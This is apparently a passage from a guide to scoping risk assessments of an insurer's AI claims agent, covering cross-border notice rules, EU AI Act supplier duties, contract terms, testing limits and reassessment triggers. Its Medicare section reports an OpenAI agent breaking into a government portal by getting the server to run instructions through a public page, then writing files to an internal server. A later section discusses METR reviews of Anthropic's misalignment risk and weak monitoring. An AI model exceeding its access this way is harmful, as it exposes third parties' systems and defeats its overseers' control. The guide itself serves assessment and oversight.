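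The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on environmental assessment across borders, requires a government to notify another country if it plans a listed activity likely to cause significant harm there. It must do this as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. The affected country can comment, and the government must take the comments into account but can still go ahead. If the two countries monitor the finished project and either finds significant harm across the border, it must inform the other immediately.

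The insurer could follow this example by telling hospitals before it changes how its agent handles bills. A clinic that knew about a new documentation rule could send the right records the first time. The insurer could still withhold the exact price limit that triggers a query, since knowing it would help billing agents charge just below it.

### What EU law requires suppliers to share

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Companies that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

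The article also assigns the provider's duties to a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The original provider must then cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

The EU has postponed Article 25 along with other high-risk rules, so suppliers do not have to follow it yet. Like Article 9, it may never apply to the invented insurer's agent.

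The duties for developers of general-purpose models are more useful now. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, developers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation must at least cover acceptable uses, the release date, the formats of inputs and outputs, and, where applicable, the type and origin of the training data. Developers who sign the transparency chapter of the voluntary code of practice also agree to answer necessary follow-up questions, normally within 14 days.

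If the insurer's commercial model is a general-purpose one, the insurer would have a legal claim to this documentation, which covers one of its nine connections. The AI Act gives it no similar claim against the price-lookup supplier or a hospital that uses a billing agent. Even the model's documentation may be vague, because the law allows developers to protect trade secrets.

### What to put in a contract

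A contract can fill some of these gaps. Besides notice of changes and a dated list of subcontractors, the insurer could ask each supplier for:

- a first report of any incident within 72 hours of discovery, even if the investigation is incomplete
- a named person to contact, with a telephone number, on both sides
- logs for any disputed claim, kept for at least six months
- permission to test the service with made-up records
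- permission to share what it learns with an independent assessor, and to state publicly that the supplier withheld something
- the same terms in the supplier's own contracts with its subcontractors.

A supplier may resist the term that lets the insurer disclose what the supplier withheld, but the term would do the supplier little harm, because the insurer could report a gap in its evidence without revealing any technical details.

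A right to end the contract when the supplier breaks these terms is useful only if the insurer could do without the service. An assessor should therefore read the contract together with the fallback plan.

### The Medicare portal breach

Contracts don't help an affected organisation that has no relationship with the company whose agent reached it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model that was researching Australian healthcare costs got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website that publishes health data. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

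Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. OpenAI described the material as aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in September.

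Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiled a timeline from news reports and OpenAI's own account.

| Date | Event | Days after access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing old training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned | 84 |
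| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency | 89 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese complained about how long the disclosure took. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

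A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 23 of the 84 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 58 days before OpenAI noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed government delays in Canberra as well. A notice sent to a general inbox is likely to wait for somebody who understands it, so the insurer's contracts should name a person to receive it.

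The breach also shows how an exclusion that sounds reasonable can miss a risk. The model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. An assessor might have given the portal little attention because it offered anonymous users only public statistics. But the server also held other files, so the assessor would have had to ask what someone could reach through the page as well as what the page published.

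The insurer could cause such an incident or be harmed by one. Its claims agent can send email to anyone and might find a way into a hospital's system. The insurer should watch its agent's outgoing traffic and know whom to call at each large hospital chain.

### Testing without the supplier's help

If a supplier refuses to answer questions, the insurer can still learn something from the service's behaviour. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the inside of the model. With outside-the-box access, the auditor may see code, data, documents and internal test results.

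| Access to the document reader | What the insurer can do | What it still will not know |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send made-up bills and check the figures that come back | Whether the supplier will change the service tomorrow |
| White-box | Find out which features of a bill confuse the reader's model | Whether staff at the supplier can open stored bills |
| Outside-the-box | Read the supplier's deletion rules, contracts and test results | Whether the supplier left something out |

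Black-box tests work well for errors that happen at a fairly steady rate. Suppose staff write 300 bills in Thai with known amounts, and the document reader gets every figure right. The true error rate could still be as high as 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The insurer should report an error rate "below about 1%" for bills like those it tested, rather than zero.

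Such tests are much worse at detecting leaks. The insurer could give each made-up patient an email address that appears nowhere else. If an advertisement or a fraudulent message arrived at one of these addresses, somebody must have leaked, sold or guessed it. But a thief might copy the whole archive and never write to anyone, so a year without such messages would be very little evidence that nothing had leaked.

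Better access does not remove the need for trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. An insurer with less access than these auditors should make correspondingly modest claims.

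### What METR could conclude about Anthropic's models

Reviews by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how withheld evidence can limit a conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other things, whether misalignment in the company's models might cause a catastrophe. It has sections on coverage dates, limitations, unreleased models and matters outside its scope. Anthropic omitted descriptions of some monitoring weaknesses from the public version to keep them out of search results and training data.

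METR's reviewers saw the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

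Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and they could tell readers so without revealing the examples. If an assessor can report only one thing about confidential material, the most useful is probably whether it made their conclusions more or less favorable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also stated the limits of their review, which they described as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

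METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but readers saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

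A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A reader needs to know both how much the reviewers saw and how much they could publish. The review with "no redactions" was the one with narrower access. The reader also needs to know the date, because the October review came out 97 days after 15 July, in a year when developers were releasing new models every few months.

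Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. She points out that companies seldom make standardised claims that outsiders could verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Brundage and colleagues are more comfortable with confidential evidence. They argue that many details are legitimately secret, and that auditors can publish a shortened report while boards and some regulators get the full one.

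Their arrangement seems reasonable for a known kind of test, such as checking whether a password policy works, because other experts already understand what a pass means. Cotra's objection is stronger when the evidence has several plausible readings, which METR reported was true of much of the redacted evidence. Outsiders then cannot check the judgement that connects the evidence to the conclusion. An assessor should give such a conclusion less weight, even when the reviewers are independent and careful.

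### A one-page scope statement

An assessor can record all this on one page. The page should also name external components and explain how limited access weakens a finding, a requirement that practitioners added to the study by Owotogbe and colleagues. The study also gives a good pattern for the claim under assessment, which should name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the pass mark and the conditions. For example, a test could show that "The claims agent pays at least 98% of claims correctly on the types of bill it received in the past year" is false, but "The claims agent is reliable" is too vague to test.

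Here is a statement for the hypothetical insurer, with invented details.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| System, date and decision | The claims agent as it ran on 1 December 2026, with its model version, instructions and tools. The insurer must decide whether the agent may keep paying up to €500 without approval |
| Protected outcomes | The insurer pays exactly what the policy owes on each claim. Only authorised people see medical records |
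| Boundary | For payments, from the writing of the bill until the six months for disputes end. For records, from their arrival until the insurer and its suppliers have deleted every copy |
| Included for payments | Hospitals' bills and billing agents, document reader, policy store, price-lookup server and its web sources, the model's decisions, payment service, staff approvals |
| Included for records | Email, document reader, translation service, price-lookup server, requests stored by the model's supplier, staff access |
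| Excluded, with reasons | Further study of translation errors, because they cause about 3% of the measured losses. The owners of web pages, because the insurer would drop an unreliable page whoever owned it |
| Assumptions at the edge | Hospital prices stay near their November level. The supplier keeps the model version fixed. Hospitals protect their own records before sending them |
| Missing evidence | The assessor tested only simulated billing agents, so real overpayments may be higher. About €22,000 of monthly losses have no known cause. The translation service will not disclose how long it keeps bills |
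| Limit on the conclusion | The payment results apply to the types of bill tested. The assessor reaches no conclusion on the privacy of foreign-language bills |
| Reopen if | The model, instructions, permissions or a supplier changes, an unknown connection appears, a record reaches the wrong person, or staff find 26 wrong payments in a monthly check of 500 claims. Review by 1 June 2027 in any case |

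The conclusion should reflect each piece of missing evidence. The translation service's refusal to answer doesn't change the payment finding, but it prevents any finding about the privacy of the bills the service reads. The unexplained €22,000 does affect the payment finding, because it puts losses even further above the insurer's monthly limit. On this evidence, the insurer should not raise the payment limit and might have to lower it.

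The assessor could respond to a gap by, for example, narrowing the conclusion, enlarging the margin of safety or recommending that the insurer wait. Just mentioning the gap in an appendix would not help the decision-maker.

### When to reopen the scope

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that a finding lapse automatically when a key condition fails. They would combine continuous automated checks on things that change quickly, reviews after major events, and periodic deep assessments of matters that change more slowly, such as governance. The insurer's statement follows the same pattern, with a monthly check, a list of events and a final date.

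Event-based triggers are simple to write but depend on somebody reporting the event. A change of model version should appear in the insurer's own logs, but a new subcontractor at the document reader might not. The assessor should note which triggers the insurer can detect itself and which depend on notice from a supplier.

A numerical trigger for reopening the assessment should allow for chance variation in wrong payments. In the loss table, 330 of every 10,000 claims led to a wrong payment from a known source, so a random monthly check of 500 claims should find 16 or 17. A trigger of 17 would cause a false alarm in nearly half of all months, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. With a trigger of 26, false alarms would occur about once in five years, and the check would still detect a doubled error rate in the first month about nine times out of ten.

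The assessor can reopen the scope without repeating the whole assessment. If the document reader switches to another translation service, the assessor should repeat the test with the 300 Thai bills and ask the new provider how it stores them. The tests of the policy store would still be valid. But if a large hospital chain starts using a billing agent, the assessor may need to repeat the long simulations, because the change affects what the insurer learns from almost every bill the chain sends.

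The insurer should also decide beforehand what happens during the review. Otherwise a busy manager could acknowledge the trigger and leave the agent running for months. Borrowing the idea of a backstop, the insurer could lower the agent's payment limit from €500 to €200 on the day a trigger occurs, and restore it only when the assessor has finished. The lower limit would give everyone a reason to complete the review.

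The Chesapeake governments have reopened their plan too. Under the agreement they updated in 2025, they will work towards the present targets until 2030, revise them by then using newer models and measurements, and aim to meet the revised targets by 2040. It makes sense to revise a target when the science improves, but this can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from moving a deadline after missing it. A revised assessment should therefore show the old limit, the result and the reason for each change.

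### Checks for a reviewer

Somebody who receives the finished statement can test it without repeating the whole assessment. These six checks would take a day or two for a system like the insurer's:

1. Compare the date on the statement with the system's change log. If a trigger has already occurred, the conclusion may have lapsed before anyone read it.
2. Pick one assumption at the edge and ask for the evidence, its date and the person who would notice if it stopped being true.
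3. List every promised improvement by an outsider. For each, ask what the insurer will do if it doesn't happen, and whether the budget still works without it.
4. Match each conclusion to the access behind it. A finding that a supplier deletes its files cannot rest on black-box tests alone.
5. Ask whether anyone withheld or redacted evidence, and in which direction it would probably have moved the conclusion.
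6. Try the notice route. Send a test message to the address that a supplier or hospital would use to report an incident, and time how long it takes to reach someone who can switch the agent off.

The last check takes little effort and can reveal a problem that would not appear in any document. If the message waits until Monday, a fault on a Friday evening could affect about 800 claims before anyone at the insurer acts. This estimate assumes that the insurer receives about 330 claims a day and that nobody is watching over the weekend.
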